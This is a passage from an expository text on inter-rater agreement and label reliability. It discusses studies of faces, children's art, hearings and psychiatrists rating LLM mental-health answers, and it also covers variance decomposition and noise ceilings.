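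### Faces, voices and posts

Studies of first impressions show the same gap. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018), 60 students rated 200 photographs of faces, with ten students rating each of six attributes. The average correlation between two raters was 0.79 for gender and 0.37 for dominance.

In the study of voices and faces described earlier, Lavan and Sutherland call gender, age and health "apparent" characteristics, and competence, trustworthiness and friendliness "inferred" ones. Their listeners heard only the first two words of a German greeting. Shared impressions accounted for more of the variance than personal taste did for the apparent characteristics, but the two contributed about equally for the inferred ones and for attractiveness and dominance. Lavan and Sutherland stress that the distinction is a matter of degree, since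 most characteristics are partly apparent and partly inferred.

*Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) presents a much larger set of ratings, called One Million Impressions. At least 30 people rated each of 1,004 computer-generated faces on each of 34 attributes. The paper distinguishes attributes that people see in a face, such as age and body fat, from those they infer, such as trustworthiness.

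Increasing the number of ratings in each average from 5 to 30 per face considerably improved a trained model's predictions of those averages for every attribute except age and feminine/masculine. Extra ratings help little when the first few people already agree, so this is indirect evidence that raters disagreed least about these two attributes.

Feminine/masculine is hard to classify as visible or inferred. Peterson and colleagues group it with trustworthiness, as a subjective and socially constructed attribute, but *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* groups masculinity with skin tone and hair colour, as "first-order" judgments that people use to form "second-order" ones such as trustworthiness. The ratings fit the second grouping better. Even if an attribute is socially constructed, nearly everyone may read its cues in the same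 way.

Agreement also varies among inferred attributes. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, asked people to rate, from −3 to +3, how a social media post portrays a person or group. Four to seven people rated each of the 1,633 pairs of a post and a target, such as Hillary Clinton or religious people.

| Quality | Alpha | Correlation between half-panel averages |
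|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Sociability | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Competence | 0.30 | 0.56 |

One of their examples is a post that accuses Clinton of hiding her emails and lying. It is labeled −3 for trust, which follows almost directly from the words, and +2 for competence, which the post doesn't mention. A rater might reason that hiding emails takes some skill, that getting caught shows a lack of it, or that the post gives no information. The scale adds to the difficulty because 0 can mean that the portrayal is neutral, that the quality doesn't apply, or that the post contains no evidence either way.

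### Five possible explanations

The gap could have several causes, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What we should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| Visible attributes have their evidence in the item | Agreement depends on how much the item reveals, even when the question stays the same |
| Raters share a definition of visible attributes | Written definitions and training close the gap |
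| The item can't settle a question about a hidden state | Information from outside the item raises agreement, but closer study of the item doesn't |
| Raters give different weights to several cues | Raters repeat their own scores but differ from each other |
| Scores for inferred attributes span a narrow range | The gap shrinks when attributes have the same spread |

**Evidence in the item.** The posts about Clinton fit this explanation, since raters agreed most on the quality that the example states most directly. Ayesh and colleagues also write that neutral was the most common label, particularly for competence, which would suggest that many posts contain little evidence about competence. But only 10% of the competence labels in their summary table are neutral, so this support is weak.

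Better evidence comes from studies that ask the same question about different kinds of item. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites earlier results on shared taste in images, measured as the correlation between one viewer's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. If the groups were large, the correlation between two individual viewers would be about the square of these values, which is 0.72 for faces and 0.10 for artworks. All of these are aesthetic judgments, so agreement must depend on the items as well as the attribute. Compared with paintings, faces seem to offer far more cues to beauty that most people respond to alike.

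Peterson and colleagues gave their raters no definitions, yet the raters disagreed little about age, presumably because everyone already knows what it means. A definition may not produce the same agreement on an inferred attribute. The KidsArtBench teachers had a written description of every score and 24 hours of calibration, but their agreement on imagination was only 0.21.

The descriptions for colour are no more precise than those for imagination. A drawing earns a 5 for colour contrast if the contrasting colours have a "striking and effective visual impact", and a 5 for imagination if its ideas are "surprising and thought-provoking". Teachers must use their own judgment to apply either description, but alpha is still 0.71 for colour contrast. The wording therefore can't explain most of the gap in agreement between the two attributes.

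Raters can also understand a word the same way but apply different standards. Kramer and colleagues included resemblance to the rater's own parents among their six attributes because they expected little agreement on it. Raters see the same face, but each compares it with different people. Peterson and colleagues suggest something similar for "familiar" and "looks like you", which their model predicted nearly as well as the disagreement among raters allowed. Imagination may have some of this problem too, since a teacher who has marked forty pieces about underwater cities will find the next one less original than a colleague who has never seen one.

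Suppose a six-year-old draws a mother with arms twice as long as her body. The child may have wanted to show a hug, or may not yet be able to draw arms in proportion. The drawing could look the same either way, but only intentional distortion can score high for deformation. Teachers therefore have to rely on assumptions about what six-year-olds usually mean and can do.

Calibration can teach raters to make the same assumptions about what a child intended, but it can't tell them what the child actually intended. Agreement was low after 24 hours of calibration, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out the others. KidsArtBench would allow a direct test if children submitted a title and a statement with their work. If hidden intentions are the problem, reading the statements should increase teachers' agreement on deformation but not on colour contrast.

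**Different weights.** Two people can see everything in a drawing accurately and still disagree about its overall quality. Imagine two judges who score imagination by how unusual the subject is and how many invented details it contains. Judge A gives the subject three times as much weight as the details, and judge B does the reverse. If the two cues vary equally and independently, the correlation between the judges' scores is:

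(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.60

Neither judge has made an error, and both would give the same scores again next week. How much they disagree also depends on the drawings. If drawings with unusual subjects also tend to have invented details, so that the two cues have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the judges' scores rises to 0.85. The weights judges give to different cues matter least when an attribute depends on a single cue, as colour richness mostly does.

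Some inferred attributes may also depend largely on one cue. In One Million Impressions, the average ratings for "happy" and "outgoing" have a correlation of 0.93. When Peterson and colleagues used their model to make faces look more outgoing, the faces could also smile more. People seem to have judged a lasting trait largely from a momentary expression, so they had little reason to disagree about how to weigh different cues. They could also agree about who is outgoing and be wrong.

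Different weights should produce stable disagreements. We can check this because Kramer and colleagues had each student rate the faces twice. The correlation between two raters estimates the proportion of variance that raters have in common. The correlation between one rater's two sets of scores also includes that rater's private but stable opinions. Subtracting the first correlation from the second gives the proportion due to private opinions, and the rest of the variance is inconsistency.

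| Attribute | Correlation between two raters | Correlation between one rater's two sets | Shared | Private but stable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.79 | 0.87 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Dominance | 0.37 | 0.62 | 37% | 25% | 38% |

With only ten raters for each attribute, these shares are rough. They suggest that the shared component is 42 points smaller for dominance than for gender, with private opinion accounting for 17 of those points and inconsistency for 25. Different weights or standards can explain the private part, but not why people changed their own answers more often. We would expect those changes if the photographs contain little clear evidence of dominance. The lower agreement on dominance therefore seems to have at least two causes.

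Any reliability coefficient is lower when the rated items are similar (see the previous section), and most KidsArtBench scores are 3 or 4. The drawings may differ less in imagination than in colour, which would lower the coefficient for imagination.

We can estimate how much this matters from a second set of ratings. Two practising teachers rescored the benchmark's 100 test drawings, and Ye and colleagues compared each teacher's scores with the labels. They report the average squared gap and quadratic kappa. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the squared gap expected if the scores were paired at random. Dividing the average squared gap by 1 minus kappa therefore gives the expected squared gap, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

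| Attribute | Teacher | Average squared gap from the label | Gap expected at random | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour richness | First | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Colour richness | Second | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Imagination | First | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Imagination | Second | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Transformation | First | 0.46 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| Transformation | Second | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

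The scores for imagination are less spread out than those for colour richness. If the spread were the same and the teachers had made the same errors, kappa for imagination would be about 0.85 for the first teacher and 0.46 for the second. The narrow range accounts for about 70% of the first teacher's gap between the two attributes, but only about 35% of the second's. It accounts for little or nothing in the case of transformation, because its scores are spread about as widely as those for colour richness.

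Lavan and Sutherland also found that both the shared and the personal contributions to impressions shrank when they used voices that varied less. Anyone comparing agreement across attributes should therefore publish the spread of the scores, since ranking attributes by alpha partly ranks them by how much the items differ.

### Visible attributes with low agreement

Line combination is an exception in KidsArtBench. The lines are visible on the paper, but alpha is 0.29, close to the values for deformation and transformation. One reason may be that the teachers were judging the lines' effect on the viewer rather than the lines themselves, since a 5 requires line combinations that create a "harmonious and engaging visual flow". This can't be the whole explanation, because a 5 for colour richness also requires harmony. Colour richness may be easier to rate because a teacher can count the colours,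 while line combination has no such simple measure.

The second set of ratings suggests that people can score line combination much more consistently than the original teachers did. The two new teachers' scores correlated with the label at 0.81 and 0.89, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 for the original teachers. If the new teachers departed from the label independently, their scores would correlate with each other at about 0.72, similar to the correlation for colour contrast in the original ratings. The comparison covers only 100 drawings, and Ye and colleagues don't say what the new teachers did differently.

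The same ratings show a different pattern for imagination, where one new teacher's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the label and the other's only 0.23. Probably only the first teacher shares the senior expert's idea of imagination. A benchmark that used just one of them as its human comparison could therefore reach very different conclusions about how well people do the task, depending on which teacher it chose.

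Recordings of property-tax hearings provide another set of exceptions. In *Gender Bias and Property Taxes*, Burtch and Zentner (2024) studied appeals by homeowners against the official valuation of their homes in Harris County, Texas. They used a language model to annotate how people behaved and sounded in the recordings. For comparison, they paid online workers to answer similar questions about a sample. The table shows how much the workers agreed with each other on the 42 recordings that had usable answers from more than one worker.

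| Alpha | Facts and behaviour | Tone of voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Homeowner's gender | – |
| 0.41–0.60 | Presents evidence, owns the property, asks someone to speak up, interrupts, raises voice | – |
| 0.21–0.40 | Hearing is online, asks someone to repeat | Sounds confident, sounds frustrated |
| 0.01–0.20 | Asks questions, disagrees aloud | Sounds defensive |
| Below 0.01 | – | Sounds nervous |

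The workers agreed less on whether a homeowner asked any questions than on whether the homeowner sounded frustrated. Burtch and Zentner point out that this apparently factual item is ambiguous, because a coder has to decide whether a rhetorical question such as "How can that be fair?" counts as a question or a complaint.

Coders probably also disagree on some visible attributes because some coders overlook them. The recordings lasted from three minutes to more than thirty, and a coder who misses one question halfway through may give the wrong answer for the whole hearing. Frustration tends to last longer, so it is harder to miss.

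Burtch and Zentner conclude that agreement doesn't necessarily depend on how subjective an item is. Their results support this for individual items, but raters still generally agree more on facts and behaviours than on tones. Six of the ten facts and behaviours have an alpha above 0.40, and none of the four tones does. The exact order within the table is uncertain because there are so few recordings.

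### Inferred attributes with high agreement

People can agree closely about descriptions of inner life. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, studied how language models answer psychological questionnaires. For the study, three psychology students rated 300 questionnaire statements on six properties after practising on 20 others. They used seven-point scales with a description at each anchor point.

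| Property of the statement | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Valence (how positive or negative it is) | 0.78 |
| Social desirability | 0.73 |
| Observable behaviour | 0.68 |
| Inner-life content | 0.65 |
| Beliefs and judgments | 0.48 |
| Dependence on the human world | 0.10 |

The students agreed almost as well on inner-life content as on observable behaviour. This fits the pattern because inner-life content is a visible attribute of a statement, even though feelings themselves are hidden. The students could tell from the wording that "I often feel lonely" refers to an inner state, without judging whether anyone actually felt lonely.

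Whether a chatbot's message mentions a feeling is largely a visible attribute, while whether it shows empathy is an inferred one. Researchers who want higher agreement can sometimes ask about a visible attribute instead of an inferred one. They then have to show that the new question still measures what they care about, because a message can mention feelings without showing empathy.

Training and detailed scales may have helped the students, but they weren't enough to produce agreement on every attribute. The last row of the table shows that the same three people, with the same kind of scale and the same practice, reached only 0.10 on how far a statement depends on specifically human circumstances. One possible reason is that the statements vary little in this respect, since psychologists wrote all 300 for humans. Another is that the property is hard to define.

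### Reliable averages of inferred attributes

A panel can produce reliable scores for an inferred attribute even when individual raters agree little. The psychologist Teresa Amabile relied on this in the consensual assessment technique, which she introduced in the early 1980s to measure creativity. Experts in a field independently rate pieces of work, using their own idea of what is creative, and researchers average the ratings if they are consistent enough. Members of the public can produce a similar result. In the creativity ratings described at the start, their reliability rose from 0.25 for one rater to 0.80 for twelve.

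The cost is a larger panel. Applied to the ICCs for KidsArtBench, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the following estimates.

| Attribute | Reliability of one teacher | Average of two teachers | Teachers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour richness | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Colour contrast | 0.70 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Deformation | 0.27 | 0.43 | 11 |
| Transformation | 0.27 | 0.42 | 11 |
| Imagination | 0.22 | 0.36 | 14 |

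A study that assigns the same number of raters to every attribute will therefore collect more colour ratings than it needs or too few imagination ratings. The final KidsArtBench labels may be more reliable than an average of two teachers' ratings because the senior expert reviewed the disagreements, but nobody measured this by having a second expert set the labels independently.

Averaging a few raters works well only if their individual ratings agree enough. For five of the six properties of questionnaire statements, the average of three students had a consistency ICC between 0.87 and 0.93. For the sixth, dependence on the human world, it was 0.36, and by the Spearman-Brown formula it would take about 22 students to reach 0.80.

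A larger panel also can't make up for evidence that every rater lacks. Fourteen teachers could measure quite reliably how imaginative a drawing seems to art teachers, which is a reasonable meaning of "imaginative" for many purposes. The definition of deformation, however, refers to the child's intention. If eleven teachers all assumed that the long arms were a mistake, they would give a reliable low score, which would be wrong if the child had meant to draw a hug.

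## What disagreement between raters consists of

A low coefficient shows that raters differ but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. Vague instructions can make even careful raters disagree, and clarifying the instructions won't help if people want different things. Suppose people rate emails for politeness from 1 to 7, and in one email a landlord tells a tenant, "I'm sure you'll want to pay by Friday." Their scores for this email might differ for four reasons.

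Some disagreement is momentary error, as when a rater skims the message or clicks 5 when they meant to click 6. The same rater might well give a different score tomorrow.

Raters may disagree because the instructions are unclear. If the instructions don't specify whether politeness means courteous wording or consideration for the reader, one rater may score the wording and another the email's likely effect on the reader. Each may do so consistently across thousands of emails.

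The item itself may be ambiguous. The rater can't tell whether the message is a friendly reminder or a veiled threat without knowing more about the landlord and the tenant.

Finally, raters may have different standards or values. Two people can agree that the landlord is applying pressure but disagree about whether that is rude.

| Source | If the same people rate again | What would reduce the disagreement |
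|---|---|---|
| Momentary error | Scores change | More care, or more ratings per item |
| Unclear instructions | Raters mostly repeat their own interpretation | Clearer instructions |
| Ambiguous item | Scores may repeat or change | More context |
| Different standards | Scores repeat | Persuasion, or a rule that imposes one standard |

### Asking the same people again

Repeated scores, such as the face ratings in the previous section, separate momentary error from stable opinion. Kramer and colleagues treat the correlation between a rater's two sets of scores as an upper bound on how well different raters can be expected to agree.

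Suppose single-rater reliability is 0.3 after we remove rater offsets, and each rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. Raters then share 30% of the variance in their scores. Another 50% is stable but specific to each rater (0.8 − 0.3), and the remaining 20% is momentary error (1 − 0.8).

Even if more care made each of these raters perfectly self-consistent, the correlation between two raters would rise only from 0.3 to 0.375 (0.3/0.8). Getting them to apply a single standard would raise it to between 0.6, if the private part of their scores disappeared, and 0.8, if that part became shared.

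Repeated ratings only separate momentary error from the other three sources, so the figure of 0.8 doesn't prove that these raters have different values. Someone who misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them the same way next month, and someone who reads the landlord's message as a threat may do so every time.

Real raters are often less consistent than those in this example. The table below compares the face ratings with two other studies. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rated pictures of events again after five months. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 online workers labeled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The last column shows the disagreement within raters divided by the disagreement between them, where disagreement is 1 minus the agreement shown.

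| What people rated | Agreement between two people | Agreement of one person with themselves | Share of disagreement that is inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of faces (correlation) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Dominance of faces (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Ambiguous pictures (correlation) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 65% |
| Short texts (identical labels) | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |
| Worked example (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 29% |

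In all three studies, most of the disagreement between people also appeared when one person rated the same items twice. This was true even for offensive language, where we might expect lasting differences of opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues' workers agreed with themselves on 74% of those texts and with each other on 68%. The estimates are rough, partly because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

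The interval between ratings also affects consistency, since people may really change their minds over several months. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two experiments in which consistency fell as the interval grew. Among more than 80,000 papers in an archive of computational linguistics, they found only 56 that reported this kind of consistency. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a check that relies less on repeated questions. A rater who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C.

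Evidence that raters differ in stable ways depends on how strictly a study defines consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Alpha between raters was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, yet every repeated rating was within one point of the first. This is weaker evidence of stable differences than it seems, because one point can be a large change on this scale. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1 and every repeat moved by exactly one point, the correlation between the first and repeated ratings would be only about 0.5.

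Even the person who devised a set of labels may not apply them consistently. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47–0.73, but the labels had kappas of only 0.17–0.29. Differences in values between people can't explain this, because there was only one rater. The passages may support several labels, or the labels may have been too vague, since they had names but no definitions.

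### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, extends this approach. It treats each condition of a rating, such as who gave it and when, as a separate source of variance. Researchers estimate how much variance each source contributes and use those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be.

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* uses a model with terms for judges, stimuli, time and each pairwise interaction. The interaction between judges and stimuli is private taste. The interaction between judges and time would capture a judge who gave lower ratings overall in the second session, and the interaction between stimuli and time would capture a painting that everyone liked less on second viewing.

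In the worked example, the private part shrinks only when we add raters, while momentary error shrinks with every extra rating:

reliability = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5/raters + 0.2/ratings)

The table applies this to ten ratings per item. For comparison, the last column swaps the two shares, so 20% of the variance is private and 50% is momentary error.

| Ten ratings per item | Raters repeat themselves at 0.8 | Raters repeat themselves at 0.5 |
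|---|---|---|
| One person, ten times | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Two people, five times each | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Five people, twice each | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Ten people, once each | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Having ten people rate each item once is always the best design for measuring the shared view, and its reliability doesn't depend on how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters and how much from each rater's inconsistency. Repeated ratings by the same people therefore help show why raters differ, but they are an inefficient way to improve the labels.

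The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp's "beholder index" is the proportion of the variance stable over time that comes from private taste. It is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, in the worked example. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Hönekopp found that only about half of this stable variance was shared for the attractiveness of faces. Kramer and colleagues obtained an index of 0.31 for attractiveness, so over two thirds was shared. They suggest that the faces they used varied more in age, which the students would have agreed about. The amount of private taste in a set of ratings therefore depends on the items, as reliability does.

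### Single items and groups of raters

A coefficient for a whole table can hide that raters agree on most items but split into two camps on a few. Suppose ten people rate the landlord's email 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and rate another email 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Both average 4. The second set has a single peak, as we would expect if people shared a view and made small errors. The first has two peaks and no ratings of 4, which suggests that raters had two interpretations or two standards. Seeing this pattern requires many ratings per item. If an item has only three ratings, 2, 2 and 6, the 6 could be a minority opinion or a slip.

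Researchers can also let raters choose several answers. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Raters chose only one answer in 83% of responses, although different raters chose different ones. Most raters seemed to have a clear opinion, so being unsure doesn't explain much of the variation.

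Raters' reasons might show what divides the camps, which the two peaks alone do not. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items of the same kind, explained their labels, and then judged their own and each other's explanations. Fewer items had more than one label after annotators reviewed their own explanations, and fewer still after they reviewed each other's. A label that its own annotator rejects is probably a mistake, but one that only her colleagues reject could be a mistake or a minority view.

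Outsiders are not good at identifying why raters disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if people disagree with each other but each give the same label when they see it again, and ambiguous or difficult if they also change their own labels. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the final categories didn't explain how consistently the raters had labelled the texts. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) also reported low agreement, with an alpha of 0.30 between two sets of labels for the causes of disagreement.

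If settled values divide raters, their group may predict their scores. Researchers can test this by holding back some ratings and checking whether knowing raters' age, gender or politics improves predictions of those ratings more than randomly shuffled group labels do. But *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that variation may come largely from individuals' reactions to particular items, more than from raters' characteristics alone. If the real labels don't improve predictions, that doesn't prove the disagreement is random, because two people of the same age and background can have opposite and equally settled views.

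### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, calculated agreement coefficients and also interviewed the experts to find out why they disagreed. They had four language models each answer 90 invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or disordered eating. The messages varied in severity and in how directly the person described the problem.

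Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes on how to apply the scales. Each then independently rated all 360 answers on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each answer. Afterwards, each psychiatrist was interviewed for 45–60 minutes. The table gives ICC(2,1) for one psychiatrist's ratings, ICC(2,k) for the average of all three, alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

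| Quality | ICC(2,1) | ICC(2,k) | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
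| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A single psychiatrist's score is not a reliable measure of any of these qualities. Range restriction may explain part of the low agreement on harm, since most answers scored near the safe end of the scale.

The raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the model's limits and recommends professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. However, large differences between raters' average scores can make alpha negative even if the raters rank the answers similarly. If B's scores had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1, the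 averages and the ICC imply that differences in severity between raters account for 60–70% of the variance on boundaries. Without those differences, the reliability of one psychiatrist would be between 0.2 and 0.3, much like the other qualities.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for an answer typically lay from their mean. They report that disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, but their figure for hallucinations (0.602) is slightly higher than those for suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566). The lowest figure was for ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is small, about a seventh of a point. It is statistically significant (p = 0.022), though comparing categories near the two ends of a list of ten makes a significant result more likely.

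In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked, "could this hurt someone?", and passed answers that avoided harm even if they offered little therapeutic help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and saw a safe but cold answer as a failure. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context, and gave high scores for boundaries only when an answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, whereas Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for an answer to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy.

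Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies that more calibration would not reconcile. The evidence for a settled difference is strongest on boundaries, where C's stated rule fits C's scores. Even there, the rubric's wording may explain part of the disagreement. The rubric reserves a 2 for answers that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 for answers that clearly state the model's role and recommend professional care where needed. It has no score for an answer that recommends professional care and doesn't overstep, but never mentions being an AI. C may have followed the words about disclaimers, and A the words about professional care.

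The harm scores also cast doubt on the claim that C had a coherent framework. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the answers as less helpful and more harmful than the other raters did, because C gave the highest scores for harm. But a 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the answers as the safest. If C instead read the scale backwards, the harm scores reflect a misunderstanding of the rubric rather than a coherent framework.

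The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement was momentary error. Three raters are also too few to test whether training or background predicts the scores. Jafari and colleagues note that demographic factors predicted disagreement in DICES, a larger set of safety ratings. They describe their study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and want other panels to repeat it.

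### Should researchers train disagreement away?

Some researchers see disagreement as a defect in the data. Craggs and McGee Wood, in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes* (2005), argue that labels are useful only if they don't depend on who assigned them and people agree on what they mean. A program trained on unreliable labels may learn patterns that are misleading or don't exist. On this view, someone who gives "curiosity" a private meaning has misunderstood the task, and recording that label as another perspective makes the data worse. The high rates of self-contradiction described above support this argument.

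Better definitions can raise agreement. In a pilot for *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), 40 online workers rated about 200 posts for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage, and alphas ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. The researchers then refined the definitions and ran a second pilot with 40 workers, where alphas ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. Agreement improved for almost every quality but remained low for most.

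For the main project, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues hired a small team, trained them in groups and held weekly discussions. Alphas were 0.44–0.63, on average 0.25 higher than in an earlier dataset labelled by isolated workers. The two datasets had different raters and comments, so training may not explain the whole gain. The researchers had also selected comments to include more examples of each quality, which tends to raise alpha when a label is rare.

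*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri et al., 2025) reports that alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds in which three experts rated product summaries. The paper attributes the rise partly to clearer guidelines. However, in the second round the experts also discussed any scores two or more points apart until they were within one point. Removing the largest disagreements was bound to raise alpha, so the increase isn't evidence that the experts would agree more on new summaries.

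Other researchers argue that disagreement carries information. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, propose collecting many people's judgments of the same item to show the range of reasonable interpretations, an approach they call "crowd truth". They also claim that outside mathematics truth is relative and closely related to consensus. That goes too far, because a crowd can share a mistake, but their method doesn't depend on the claim.

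In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) defines human label variation as plausible differences between labels, and distinguishes it from errors such as slips of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that only one person can be right. In one dataset of sentence pairs that she cites, at least 20% of items had this kind of variation. If researchers publish only the majority label, nobody can later recover the other plausible answers, so she wants them to release every annotator's labels. Developers can then train models on the spread of ratings. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise treating human disagreement as technical noise.

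Stricter guidelines can raise agreement by imposing one rater's standard on the others. The three psychiatrists would be far more consistent under a rule that no answer may score above 2 for boundaries unless it says it comes from an AI. But that is C's standard, and the resulting labels would not show that A disagreed with it. Discussion can have the same effect if less confident raters give way. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' annotators agreed about moral outrage, but none described themselves as politically centrist or right of centre, so their agreement may not extend to people who do.

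Both arguments can be right about different ratings in the same table, and Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is still an open problem. A rise in alpha after new guidelines doesn't show which argument is right in a particular case, because alpha would rise whether the guidelines cleared up a misunderstanding or imposed one interpretation.

A better test would randomly assign new raters to the old or the new guidelines, have them work separately, and ask them to rate the items again a few weeks later. If the old wording was the problem, raters should accept the new definition as what they had meant. Their average scores should also predict something outside the ratings, such as whether readers of an answer later seek help, at least as well as scores under the old guidelines. If the new guidelines impose one interpretation, most of the change in ratings will come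 from raters who favored a different one, and many of them will still object when asked for their own opinion.

For boundaries, researchers could replace the single scale with one question about whether the answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI, and another about whether leaving that statement out is acceptable. Psychiatrists should agree almost perfectly on the first, because the statement is either visible in the text or missing. If they disagree on the second and give the same replies a month later, they have different standards. If separating the questions removes the disagreement, the rubric caused it.

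## The limit that unreliable ratings put on a model's score

When the labels contain rater error, even a perfect model can't match them exactly. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get on average. If the score is a correlation and the labels are panel means, the ceiling is the square root of the labels' reliability.

To derive this, write each label as L = T + e. T is the item's true value, meaning the average score it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters, and e is the error left in the panel mean. Reliability, R, is the variance of T divided by the variance of L. A perfect predictor outputs T for every item. The errors are unrelated to T, so the covariance of T and L is just the variance of T:

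r(T, L) = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(L)) = sd(T) / sd(L) = √R

Now suppose a second panel of the same size rates the same items, giving labels L′. The covariance between the two sets of labels is again the variance of T, but this time both sets contain error:

r(L, L′) = var(T) / (sd(L) × sd(L′)) = R

The averages of 12 creativity ratings described earlier had a reliability of 0.80. A second panel's averages should therefore correlate with them at 0.80, and a perfect model's predictions at 0.89. The model's correlation is higher because its predictions add no error of their own. For a single rater with a reliability of 0.25, the correlations would be 0.25 for a second rater and 0.50 for a perfect model, which is the largest possible gap between a reliability and its square root.

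The idea goes back to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 showed how to correct a correlation for attenuation, the weakening caused by measurement error:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A trained model usually gives the same output each time it sees an item, so its reliability is 1 and the correction depends only on the labels' reliability, R. A perfect model has a corrected r of 1, so its observed r is √R.

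Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, also allow for instability in the model. They trained ten versions of each model, from different random starting points, to predict how authentic 25 people found AI-generated images. They then lowered the ceiling to √(label reliability × model reliability), where model reliability is the average correlation between versions. The lower ceiling is useful for judging a type of model by its typical version, but it isn't a limit set by the ratings, since averaging the ten versions' predictions would remove much of the instability.

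### Reliability or its square root?

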